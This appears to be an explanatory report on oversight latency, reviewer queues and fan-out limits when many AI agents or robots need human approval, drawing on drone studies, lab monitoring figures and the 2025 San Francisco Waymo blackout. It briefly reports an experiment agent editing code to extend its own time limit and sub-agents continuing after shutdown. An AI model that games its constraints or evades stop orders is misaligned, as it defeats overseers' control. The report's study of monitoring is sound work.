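# Human oversight delays and bottlenecks when many automated agents act at once

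## What human authorisation is and where the time goes

Human authorisation means that an automated agent needs a person's permission to take certain actions, or may act freely while a person keeps the power to stop it. An agent is software, a vehicle or a drone that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step instruction. A reviewer is a person with the authority to approve, refuse or stop those actions. Authorisation is simple with one agent and one attentive reviewer, but becomes difficult when many agents share a few reviewers, because a person answers one request at a time while agents can make hundreds at once, as Waymo's driverless taxis did during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

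### One approval request, from start to finish

Suppose a coding agent at a software company is tidying up an old project, and at 14:00 it produces a command that would delete a database table. A language model by itself only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, explains that a surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions on real machines and can hold some of those actions at a checkpoint until a person approves them. Here the harness holds the deletion and posts an approval request, a request for a reviewer to permit the action before the agent takes it.

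The reviewer is an engineer with several other agents running. She sees the notice at 14:04, but two requests are ahead of it, so she reaches this one at 14:09. She spends until 14:12 finding out what the table contains and whether any other program still reads from it. She takes another twenty seconds to decide to refuse. About a second later the harness delivers the refusal, and the agent looks for another way to do the job.

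| Part of the delay | Starts when | Ends when | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | the need for human authority arises | a reviewer knows of it | 4 min |
| Queueing | a reviewer knows of it | the reviewer turns to it | 5 min |
| Understanding | the reviewer turns to it | the reviewer knows what the action would do | 3 min |
| Deciding | the reviewer knows what the action would do | the reviewer has chosen | 20 s |
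| Transmitting | the reviewer has chosen | the choice takes effect | 1 s |

Oversight latency is the time from when human authority is needed to when the human decision takes effect, which is 12 minutes and 21 seconds in this example. Service time is the part the reviewer spends understanding the request and deciding on it, here 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A company that timed only its engineers' work on each request would therefore miss nearly three quarters of the delay.

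Queueing is the part of the delay that grows just because there are other agents. Even if the engineer reviews each request as quickly and carefully as before, the fifth agent's request has to wait behind the other four.

Understanding a request depends on how much context it includes, which is often very little. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a test by the company Sakana AI of its "AI Scientist", an agent for running experiments. The testers had set a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A reviewer asked to approve that edit would see one changed number in a file. To refuse it for the right reason, the reviewer would have to know that a person had chosen the number on purpose.

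Transmitting the decision seems to take almost no time in the example, but only because a single agent was waiting for it. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone shuts down a supervising agent, but the several sub-agents it started and gave work to carry on unseen. The reviewer made the decision on time, but it has not taken effect for those sub-agents. An approval can also be out of date when it arrives. If the database has changed in the twelve minutes since the agent asked, an approval sent at 14:12 is based on the database as it was at 14:00. This is one reason to follow Reid and colleagues' advice to check authority again at the moment of each privileged action, particularly after a delay.

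### Before, during or after the action

A human in the loop approves each action before the agent takes it. A human on the loop watches agents that act without asking and intervenes when something looks wrong. In after-the-fact review, a person examines records of what agents have already done. Real products combine these approaches. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the system would request permission before consequential actions and that the user could interrupt it at any point (quoted in Passi and Singh).

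With a human in the loop, queueing is usually the delay to worry about. The reviewer should notice a request quickly because the system alerts them to it, and a slow answer mostly delays the work because the agent is paused. An exception is a car that stops in a junction to wait for an answer, where the wait itself can be dangerous. With a single agent, the delay is mainly the time the reviewer spends on the request, but with fifty agents and one reviewer, most of it can easily be time spent in the queue.

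That cost bears on which actions should go to a person at all. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats oversight as the allocation of scarce human attention, and argues that any rule for when an agent should pause and ask has to set the cost of the interruption against the risk of letting the agent act alone. Foster puts this in words; a simple inequality makes the role of delay visible. Asking is worthwhile when

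*q p L > r + w T*

where *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *q* the chance that the reviewer would catch it, *r* the cost of the reviewer's attention, *w* the cost of each minute the agent stands idle, and *T* the oversight latency in minutes. Suppose one action in a thousand would do $50,000 of damage, the reviewer catches nine in ten of those, a review costs $5 and an idle agent costs $1 a minute. The left side is then $45, and asking pays as long as the answer comes within 40 minutes. If a tired reviewer catches only three in ten, the left side falls to $15 and the limit drops to 10 minutes. The action is exactly as dangerous as it was. A long queue and careless review both push an organisation towards letting its agents go ahead unasked, and they tend to arrive together. The inequality is a poor guide to very large or irreversible losses, where *L*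 swamps any plausible waiting cost; for irreversible actions Foster wants a stronger justification before the agent proceeds.

With a human on the loop, the agent keeps working during the delay, so the number of unwanted actions is roughly its rate of action multiplied by the latency. Noticing matters most here, because no request arrives to prompt the reviewer. Passi and Singh, who study coding agents in a computational biology laboratory, point out that a pause button is little help to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They list four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention, which depends on the other three. They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, since people who rarely see a failure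 grow complacent. If so, more reliable agents will fail less often, but people will take longer to notice the failures that remain. Once someone has noticed, transmission matters too, especially when the stop order has to reach many agents.

In after-the-fact review, people usually spend the most time working out what happened. Reid and colleagues observe that when several agents share a task, the planning and discussion behind a decision are scattered across their separate records, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning. Any harm has already happened by the time of the review, but delay still affects how much anyone can undo and how often the agent repeats the mistake before somebody finds it.

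### Why AI laboratories now face the question

AI companies use many of their own agents to build their next models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories measure and publish three things: how much of AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the fullest account of the oversight numbers. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month.

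No laboratory could have a person review every action before it happens at that scale. A billion decisions in August is about 370 a second. If each took a reviewer only ten seconds, some 3,700 people would have to be reviewing at any moment, day and night, which would require a staff of well over 15,000 working ordinary weeks. If all the decisions came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour. A human on the loop who noticed a problem ten minutes late would then be seven or eight decisions behind a single agent, and about 7,500 behind a thousand agents with the same fault.

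Anthropic uses an automated reviewer, a program that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. According to Mint, an online monitor checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person each week.

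So people at Anthropic see a very small share of what the agents do, and mostly after the fact. Anthropic publishes a latency measure alongside coverage and escalation rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes latency as how long agent activity takes to be reviewed. The "seconds" are the speed of a program and don't indicate how soon a person's decision would take effect in one of the 50 escalated cases.

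The averages also hide sudden surges in demand. One block in 47,000 decisions is roughly 690 blocks a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, that would be 57 hours of work a day, which a small team could manage in shifts. But if a single event, such as a failed login service, made a thousand agents need a person within the same minute, it would create 83 hours of work at five minutes each.

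OpenAI's more recent figures suggest that its use of coding agents is growing fast. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put the median researcher's daily use at $2,400 at list prices, up 62 per cent in a month, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000, up 105 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean that more agents are running, because spending also rises when each agent runs longer. People are still heavily involved. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed on their own in 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight.

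The law has also begun to require human oversight, though not mainly of coding agents. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article sets no maximum delay for any of this. Under an amending law that took effect in July 2026, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*National Law Review*, July 2026).

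### Agents multiply faster than reviewers

Starting another agent takes a command and some computing power, and an agent with permission to start sub-agents can do it without human involvement. A reviewer must know the system well enough to recognise a bad request and have real authority to refuse it. Passi and Singh advise organisations to assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise it needs, none of which can be provided quickly. In software research, the qualified people are mostly the same engineers whose work the agents have taken over, so reviewing takes time away from their other work.

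OpenAI's report allows a rough comparison between the growth of safety work and the growth of spending on agents. Documented work in its safety and alignment research rose by 77 per cent between January and September, or about 7 per cent a month, through new hires and researchers moving from other areas. The median researcher's spending on agents rose by 62 per cent in a single month. The gap is wide, although safety researchers are not the same as reviewers and one month is a short period to measure.

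At Anthropic the effect has already appeared in ordinary work. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck there, and connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If a share *h* of the original time goes to human review, and agents do everything else *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

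*1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)*

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Take a project in which review used to fill a tenth of the time. Agents that work twenty times faster make the project about seven times faster, and review now fills more than two thirds of what is left. Faster agents would barely help from there. The pressure falls on the reviewers to hurry.

Reid and colleagues describe oversight saturation, the condition in which agents act faster and in greater volume than the people overseeing them can keep up with. It can arise even where one organisation controls every agent and has full power over the system. As the volume rises, reviewers come to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task, a tendency known as automation bias. Repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. Over a longer period they may lose the skills they would need to spot an error.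 Reid and colleagues stress that saturation can be present without any outward sign well before any particular failure gets through.

This makes short latency an ambiguous sign. A reviewer who approves everything after two seconds keeps the queue empty, and a manager who watched only the waiting time would think all was well. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and track several measures together, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each request, and how often reviewers catch planted errors. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Extra reviewers will rarely be available in time for a sudden surge, so the system will usually have to slow down or pause agents.

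The framework covers the middle of the process well, using queue age to measure queueing and dwell time to measure understanding and deciding. It has no direct measure of how long a problem exists before anyone notices it, or of how long a decision takes to reach the agents, and those are the delays that matter most when agents act without asking. The framework draws on earlier research into automation and fatigue rather than an experiment of its own, and it leaves each organisation to work out how much one reviewer can handle.

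## How many agents one person can supervise

Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have studied how many machines one person can supervise. Their usual measure is fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise while all of them perform acceptably. The simplest formula for fan-out needs only two measurements, and most later research explains why it gives too high a number.

### Neglect time and interaction time

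Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to correct it, including the time to work out what is wrong, choose a remedy and communicate it to the agent. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, illustrate neglect time with a robot that crosses a field of rocks and trees in a direction set by the user and stops when it meets an obstacle. Its neglect time is how long it travels before stopping, which is shorter when obstacles are denser. Other machines' performance declines gradually, so the user has to choose a minimum acceptable level and measure how long the machine stays above it. Neglect time therefore depends on the task and the user's standards as well as the machine.

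Suppose a person has just put one agent right. She has NT minutes before it needs her again, and each of the others takes IT minutes, so she can deal with NT/IT of them in the meantime. Adding the first agent back in gives

*FO = NT/IT + 1*

If an agent works alone for 10 minutes (neglect time, NT) and then needs 1 minute of attention (interaction time, IT), the fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, is 11. Olsen and Goodrich get the same result from the share of the person's time that each agent takes up. That share is IT/(IT + NT), here one eleventh, so eleven agents take up all of her time. The formula describes someone who is never idle and always moves at once to the agent that needs her.

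A higher fan-out isn't necessarily an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by making the robot slower. A robot that took its orders in formal logic might run alone for much longer, but writing them could take so long that the user had less free time than before.

Interaction time also tends to grow as agents are added. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides it into four parts: checking on all the robots and choosing which to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first part takes longer with more robots, and the second takes longer when their situations are more varied. Suppose that in the example each agent after the first adds six seconds to every interaction. With eleven agents, an interaction would take two minutes instead of one, and the person could keep up with only seven.

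### Adding the time agents spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for the time an agent waits before anyone attends to it:

*FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1*

The waiting time, WT, is the time an agent spends in the queue plus the time before the person notices that it needs help. If each agent in the example waits 1.5 minutes, the fan-out falls from 11 to 5 (10/2.5 + 1).

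Oversight latency is the sum of IT and WT. The engineer in the database example spent 3 minutes and 20 seconds on the request, but the whole delay was more than 12 minutes. If her coding agents worked for an hour between requests, she could supervise nearly nineteen of them according to the original formula, but fewer than six according to the corrected one.

The correction is cautious because it counts every minute an agent waits as a minute of the person's time. This makes sense when she hasn't noticed the agent's problem, but less sense when the agent is queued while she helps another. The waiting time also depends on the number of agents, so a figure measured with four may be badly wrong for ten. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

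### The experiment with four drones

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Nine were officers or officer cadets and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. The drones followed routes planned in advance, and participants had to replan when something unexpected happened. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such events and one with thirteen.

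Three participants worked at each of four levels of automation. At the manual level they saw the schedule as a text table, and at the passive level they saw it as a coloured timeline. At the active level the computer also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to avoid them. At the highest level, which Cummings and Mitchell call superactive, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This is known as management by exception. Software recorded three kinds of wait from mouse clicks and time stamps.

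| Kind of wait | What the software counted | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | from selecting a drone to sending it a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| In the queue | several drones needed help and the participant went straight from one to the next | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| Unnoticed | a drone needed help while the participant was inactive | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into their formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation. The smallest fall, 36 per cent, was under management by exception, where the computer had taken over most routine actions. These falls are only predicted, as every participant had four drones and the experiment didn't measure how many each could have managed. Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small number of participants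 limits how far the results generalise.

Unnoticed waits made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. One reason they took up more time than queueing is that a queue forms only when at least two drones need help at about the same time, which can't happen very often with four. A queue also shortens as the person works through it, whereas an unnoticed problem lasts until somebody looks. These waits typically began when a participant forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger area without redirecting it.

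Some of the computer's help made this worse. At the active level, participants with nothing urgent to do became absorbed in perfecting the future schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. Large queues then formed late in the busier session, when several difficult replans were needed at about the same time. Management by exception removed the need to arm and fire by hand, but participants still had to notice when a route needed changing.

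The method may overstate the problem somewhat, since someone thinking about a drone without touching the mouse could look as if they hadn't noticed it. The balance between slow noticing and queueing would also change with more agents. If forty agents asked for help in the same minute, the reviewer would notice the first request at once, and most of the delay would come from queueing.

### How firm is the 70 per cent limit?

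Cummings and Mitchell also repeat a claim that people perform significantly worse when they are busy for more than 70 per cent of their available time. The original fan-out formula assumes they can be busy for all of it. If 70 per cent is the real limit, the person in the first example could supervise seven agents instead of eleven.

In its background, the paper attributes the claim that performance drops at 70 per cent to several studies and cites three earlier works, including a 2007 paper by Cummings and Guerlain on how many autonomous vehicles an operator can control. The drone experiment measured waits and didn't test this claim. The paper also doesn't specify how large the drop is or whether it is sudden or gradual.

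Utilisation is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood observe that most of an interaction happens in the user's mind, so counting clicks and keystrokes misses much of the work. Two companies could give quite different figures for the same reviewer, depending on how they counted time spent thinking. Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it lumps different kinds of interaction together.

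The 70 per cent figure is best treated as a rule of thumb from vehicle control. It is a sensible point to start worrying, and queueing theory gives a separate reason to leave reviewers some spare time. But these studies don't establish it as a limit for people who approve software agents' actions, and a reviewer who is busy much less than 70 per cent of the time can still miss things. In the example with a 1.5-minute wait, a person supervising five agents is busy for only 5 minutes in every 12.5, or 40 per cent of the time.

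### What people believe an agent can do

Neglect time also depends on the person. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by putting simulated robots in random places, giving them random goals and timing how long they made progress. These times were much longer than the neglect times in real use. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and often gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. Olsen and Wood got a better fit by timing each robot from one command until it either stopped making progress or received another command.

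*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds this observation into a new model. It splits neglect time into the time a robot can actually operate by itself and the time a person thinks it can. The robot's actual ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the person's estimate, the further fan-out falls below that limit.

A person can keep fewer agents working if she overestimates or underestimates how long they can work alone. For example, she can supervise 11 agents that each work alone for 10 minutes and then need 1 minute of attention. If she trusts each agent for only 4 minutes, she returns too early and can handle only 5. If she trusts each for 20 minutes, they work for 10 minutes and then sit idle until she returns, so only about 5 of the 11 are working at any moment.

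*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulation that measures these quantities, and the 2025 study probably used it or a similar one. The player directs a team of robots around a map to find keys and open locks before time runs out. Nobody can finish in time by steering only one robot, so the player has to leave robots to work alone. During each interaction, the player estimates how long that robot will work independently, which sets a countdown timer. The simulation calculates the true time from the distance and the robot's speed. It also records how many robots are active each second, which gives a direct measure of fan-out to compare with the formulas.

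Perkins and colleagues found that, as they had predicted, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and that the new model was more accurate. A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), found the same advantage in a less predictable setting. Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), covers three experiments and also examines commands to whole groups of robots. These commands let one person direct a larger team but made it harder to see what any single robot was doing or to redirect it.

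People in these experiments have unusually good information. The player has a timer for every robot, and each robot stops when it finishes. A coding agent's user has to guess how long the agent can be trusted to work alone, and if the guess is too long, the agent may keep working after it has gone wrong.

### From drones to coding agents

The classic formula assumes that agents are interchangeable and independent, but coding agents are often neither. One may be fixing a spelling mistake while another rewrites a payment system, and the first agent's change can break the second's work.

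How long agents work alone varies widely. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code worked without human intervention for about 45 seconds at the median. At the 99.9th percentile, it worked for over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous October. If each interaction takes one minute of a person's attention, 45 seconds would give a fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) of less than 2, and 45 minutes would give 46. Neither figure is a true neglect time, the time an agent can work before it needs attention, because agents have improved since then and some runs must have ended when the agent finished. But with such a wide spread, an average fan-out is of little use for predicting how many agents a person can supervise at a given time.

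Requests also vary, from a routine test run that a reviewer can approve in seconds to something like the database deletion. Switching between such different jobs adds to the time spent recalling what each agent was doing. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that this switching time mattered for drones too, but couldn't separate it from the rest of the interaction time.

It is also harder to tell when a coding agent needs help. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly toward its target while heading into a dead end. A coding agent can likewise write a lot of working code for the wrong purpose. It is still performing well when measured by its output, so nobody can say exactly when its neglect time ended.

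The drone research can be used to account for a reviewer's time. It also gives good reason to expect that estimates that leave out waiting and trust will be too high. Its numbers of agents don't transfer to other settings, and Cummings and Mitchell advise caution in applying their results to other domains.

### Managing agents at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 16 October 2026), Anthropic's study of its own staff, concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The study draws on internal data and 17 interviews, and it cautions that much of what Anthropic does can't be copied across the economy, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

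Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that what a study calls meta-work (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems) rose from 10 per cent of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. These are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much of their working time employees spend supervising agents. Meta-work also includes building tools that make agents' work easier to see, which might reduce the time each interaction takes later.

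In an April 2026 staff survey, 20 per cent of Anthropic employees said their job had moved from doing tasks to managing Claudes, as they call their agents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). One engineer compared the work to looking after several children who all raise concerns with equal urgency. The engineer was describing the first of Olsen and Wood's four parts, choosing which agent to help, which takes longer when every request looks equally important.

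Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for human input took up 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, specifies that this is a share of interactive session time, so it doesn't describe agents that run without a user. Business Today lists instructions, decisions, feedback and approvals among the things agents pause for. The 80 per cent therefore includes both agents that have finished a task and need a new one and agents waiting for permission to delete a database. If it also includes time when people leave sessions open during lunch or meetings, it is an even poorer measure of approval delays.

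The six-to-one ratio is also hard to interpret because agents spend 80 per cent of their time waiting. If an agent's hours include waiting, there are six open sessions for each person at work, and just over one of them is busy on average. If the hours include only active work, there are about thirty open sessions for each person.

An agent that waits 80 per cent of the time waits four minutes for every minute it works, so the corrected fan-out formula gives 1/4 + 1, or 1.25. By that measure, almost nobody at Anthropic should be running two agents. People there run more because a paused coding agent usually does no harm. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If an idle agent costs very little, it can be sensible to start several and let them wait. This argument is weaker for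 a drone circling over enemy territory, which is less safe while it waits, and it doesn't apply to an agent that keeps acting while nobody is watching.

For agents that can pause safely, the tighter limit may be how much of their work a person can examine. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Reading alone would bring utilisation to 50 per cent, before the employees had checked or decided anything.

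## What happens when many agents ask at once

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the fan-out formula by adding the time agents spend waiting, but they had to measure those waits by watching people supervise four drones. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, lets us calculate the time in the queue from how often requests arrive and how fast reviewers answer them. It also explains how a team with time to spare on an ordinary day can fall hours behind after a single event.

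### One reviewer and a steady stream of requests

In the simplest queue, one reviewer answers requests in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of λ an hour. The reviewer can answer an average of μ an hour, so her average service time is 1/μ hours. Service times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The model assumes that the time left on a review doesn't depend on how long she has already spent on it.

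Let *W* be the mean time from a request's arrival to its answer, and *L* the mean number of requests waiting or under review. A new request finds *L* others ahead of it on average. Each of them takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new one, which gives

*W = (L + 1)/μ*

*L* and *W* are also linked in another way. If 60 requests arrive every hour and each stays for 2 minutes, there are two present at any moment on average. In general, *L = λW*. Putting λ*W* in place of *L* and solving for *W* gives

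*W = 1/(μ − λ)*

The delay therefore depends on the reviewer's spare capacity, μ − λ, which is the number of extra requests she could answer in an hour. The table shows what happens to a reviewer who can answer 90 requests an hour, or one every 40 seconds.

| Requests an hour (λ) | Utilisation | Mean time to an answer | One request in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | 2 min | 6 min |
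| 80 | 89% | 6 min | 18 min |
| 88 | 98% | 30 min | 90 min |

Going from 60 to 80 requests an hour gives the reviewer a third more work and triples the delay. Going from 80 to 88 adds a tenth more work and multiplies the delay by five. The delay grows faster than the workload because of random variation in when requests arrive and how long they take to review. At 88 requests an hour the reviewer has almost no slack, so she needs a long time to catch up when several requests arrive close together or one takes unusually long. If requests arrive faster than she can answer them, the backlog of unanswered requests grows for as long as that continues.

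Leaving reviewers some spare time also shortens the wait for an answer. The mean time to an answer is a little over three times the service time at 70 per cent utilisation, ten times at 90 per cent and twenty times at 95 per cent. The curve is smooth, so 70 per cent is not a threshold, but a manager who plans for 95 per cent should expect long queues even if the reviewer never gets tired.

### A burst of 300 requests

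Suppose the usual 60 requests an hour keep arriving, and at noon one event makes another 300 agents ask at once. At 90 answers an hour, the last of the 300 waits about 3 hours and 20 minutes. By then, about 200 ordinary requests have joined the queue behind them. The reviewer answers 90 requests an hour while 60 more arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour and she doesn't clear it until 10 pm.

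The last request in a burst of *B* waits *B*/μ hours, and the backlog clears after *B*/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that usually arrive per hour. If 80 requests usually arrived per hour instead of 60, the last of the 300 would still wait 3 hours and 20 minutes, but the backlog would last 30 hours.

Agents that had nothing to do with the event do most of the waiting. In the original example, 600 ordinary requests arrive during the ten hours and wait an average of 1 hour and 40 minutes instead of 2 minutes.

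Monthly averages hide almost all of this delay. Suppose reviewers staff the desk around the clock and one such burst happens each month. It adds 300 requests to about 44,000, or less than 1 per cent, and raises the monthly mean time to an answer from 2 minutes to about 4. A manager who saw only that mean would have little reason to suspect that 900 requests had waited an average of 1 hour and 40 minutes, or that the backlog had lasted ten hours.

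### Why a shared pool absorbs some surges and not others

Companies with many reviewers can make delays much shorter than in the single-reviewer example by having the reviewers share one queue. Suppose ten reviewers have separate queues and each receives 80 requests an hour. A request then takes six minutes on average, including the wait, and one reviewer may be idle while another has five requests waiting. If all ten share a queue, a request waits only when everyone is busy. Together they can review 900 requests an hour and 800 arrive, so the average wait is at most 1/(900 − 800) hours, or 36 seconds. Adding 40 seconds for the review brings the average total to at most 76 seconds, with the reviewers as busy as before.

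Sharing works because independent requests tend to balance out. If 3,000 agents each independently have a 2 per cent chance of needing help in a given hour, 60 ask on average. The standard deviation is about 8, so an hour with more than 90 requests is very rare.

This balancing disappears when a single event, called a common cause, makes many agents need help at once. Suppose the same 3,000 agents never need help individually, but in any hour there is a 2 per cent chance of an event that makes all of them ask. The average is still 60 requests an hour, but typically none arrive for about two days and then 3,000 arrive at once. A reviewer who answers 90 an hour would need about 33 hours to answer them all.

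Whether a shared pool helps with a burst depends on how many of its agents are affected by the event that causes it. If 300 extra requests come from one of the ten groups, the pool can answer them all in 20 minutes. If every group sends 300 extra requests, the last one waits 3 hours and 20 minutes, just as it would with separate queues.

The number of agents per reviewer therefore poorly predicts how a team will cope in a crisis. Two companies with the same ratio can face different risks, depending on what their agents have in common. Robotaxis in one city share a power grid and a mobile network. Coding agents at one company may share a model, a login service and a set of permission rules, and a fault in any of these can affect every agent, wherever it is running.

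### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases, though, the car asks one of Waymo's remote assistants to confirm that it is safe to proceed. It then waits for an answer, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services.

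Waymo's cars usually get a quick answer when they request confirmation, and they had no notable trouble for the first few hours of the blackout. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose well above normal. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, described a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

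The city's fullest account is the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the emergency management, fire and police departments. The timeline below combines the two filings with the utility's start time, from Smart Cities Dive (2025), and the mayor's text messages. The *San Francisco Chronicle* obtained the messages, which appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

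| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The outage begins. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own sites have lost power. |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal. |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, and a stalled Waymo car blocks its way. |
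| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's emergency line about the ambulance. |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a car that is keeping a fire crew from a fire in Chinatown, and is still on hold at 5:53. |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire crew. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |
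| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA doesn't report how the delay affected the patient.

The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes the true number of incidents was higher, because staff were too busy to record everything. It also warns against blaming the cars for all the disruption. Emergency operators received about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars.

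When Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, it stopped new trips from adding to the load, but cars already on the road still had to finish their trips, park or return to a depot. These cars could still send requests, and any that drove through the blackout area could encounter more dark signals. This may be one reason reports peaked in the two hours after the suspension, although people also report some incidents late.

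### Did 1,500 robotaxis stall?

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis. Both figures seem to be counts of stalls that were misreported as counts of vehicles.

Waymo recorded 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo vehicles operated there during those hours, so some must have stalled more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco also concluded. The average was nearly two stoppages per vehicle.

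Waymo says some of the 1,593 stalls may have been due to erratic drivers, heavy traffic or ordinary obstructions such as a congested merge, rather than dark signals. The company has an interest in a lower count, and the city can't check the breakdown because Waymo treats the time and place of each stall as confidential. The public figures therefore give only an upper limit on the number of long waits for confirmation.

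The counts also don't show how long the waits lasted, since a three-minute stall and a two-hour stall each count as one event. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. SFCTA reported at least 63 such retrievals. A Waymo spokesperson gave KQED nearly the same total, with 62 by the company's own roadside crews or tow trucks and two by first responders. City records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

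### The emergency line became a second queue

First responders who find a Waymo car in their way can call a special line and ask the company to move it. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to this line and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them. SFMTA can't give an exact breakdown but says that most of this time was on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

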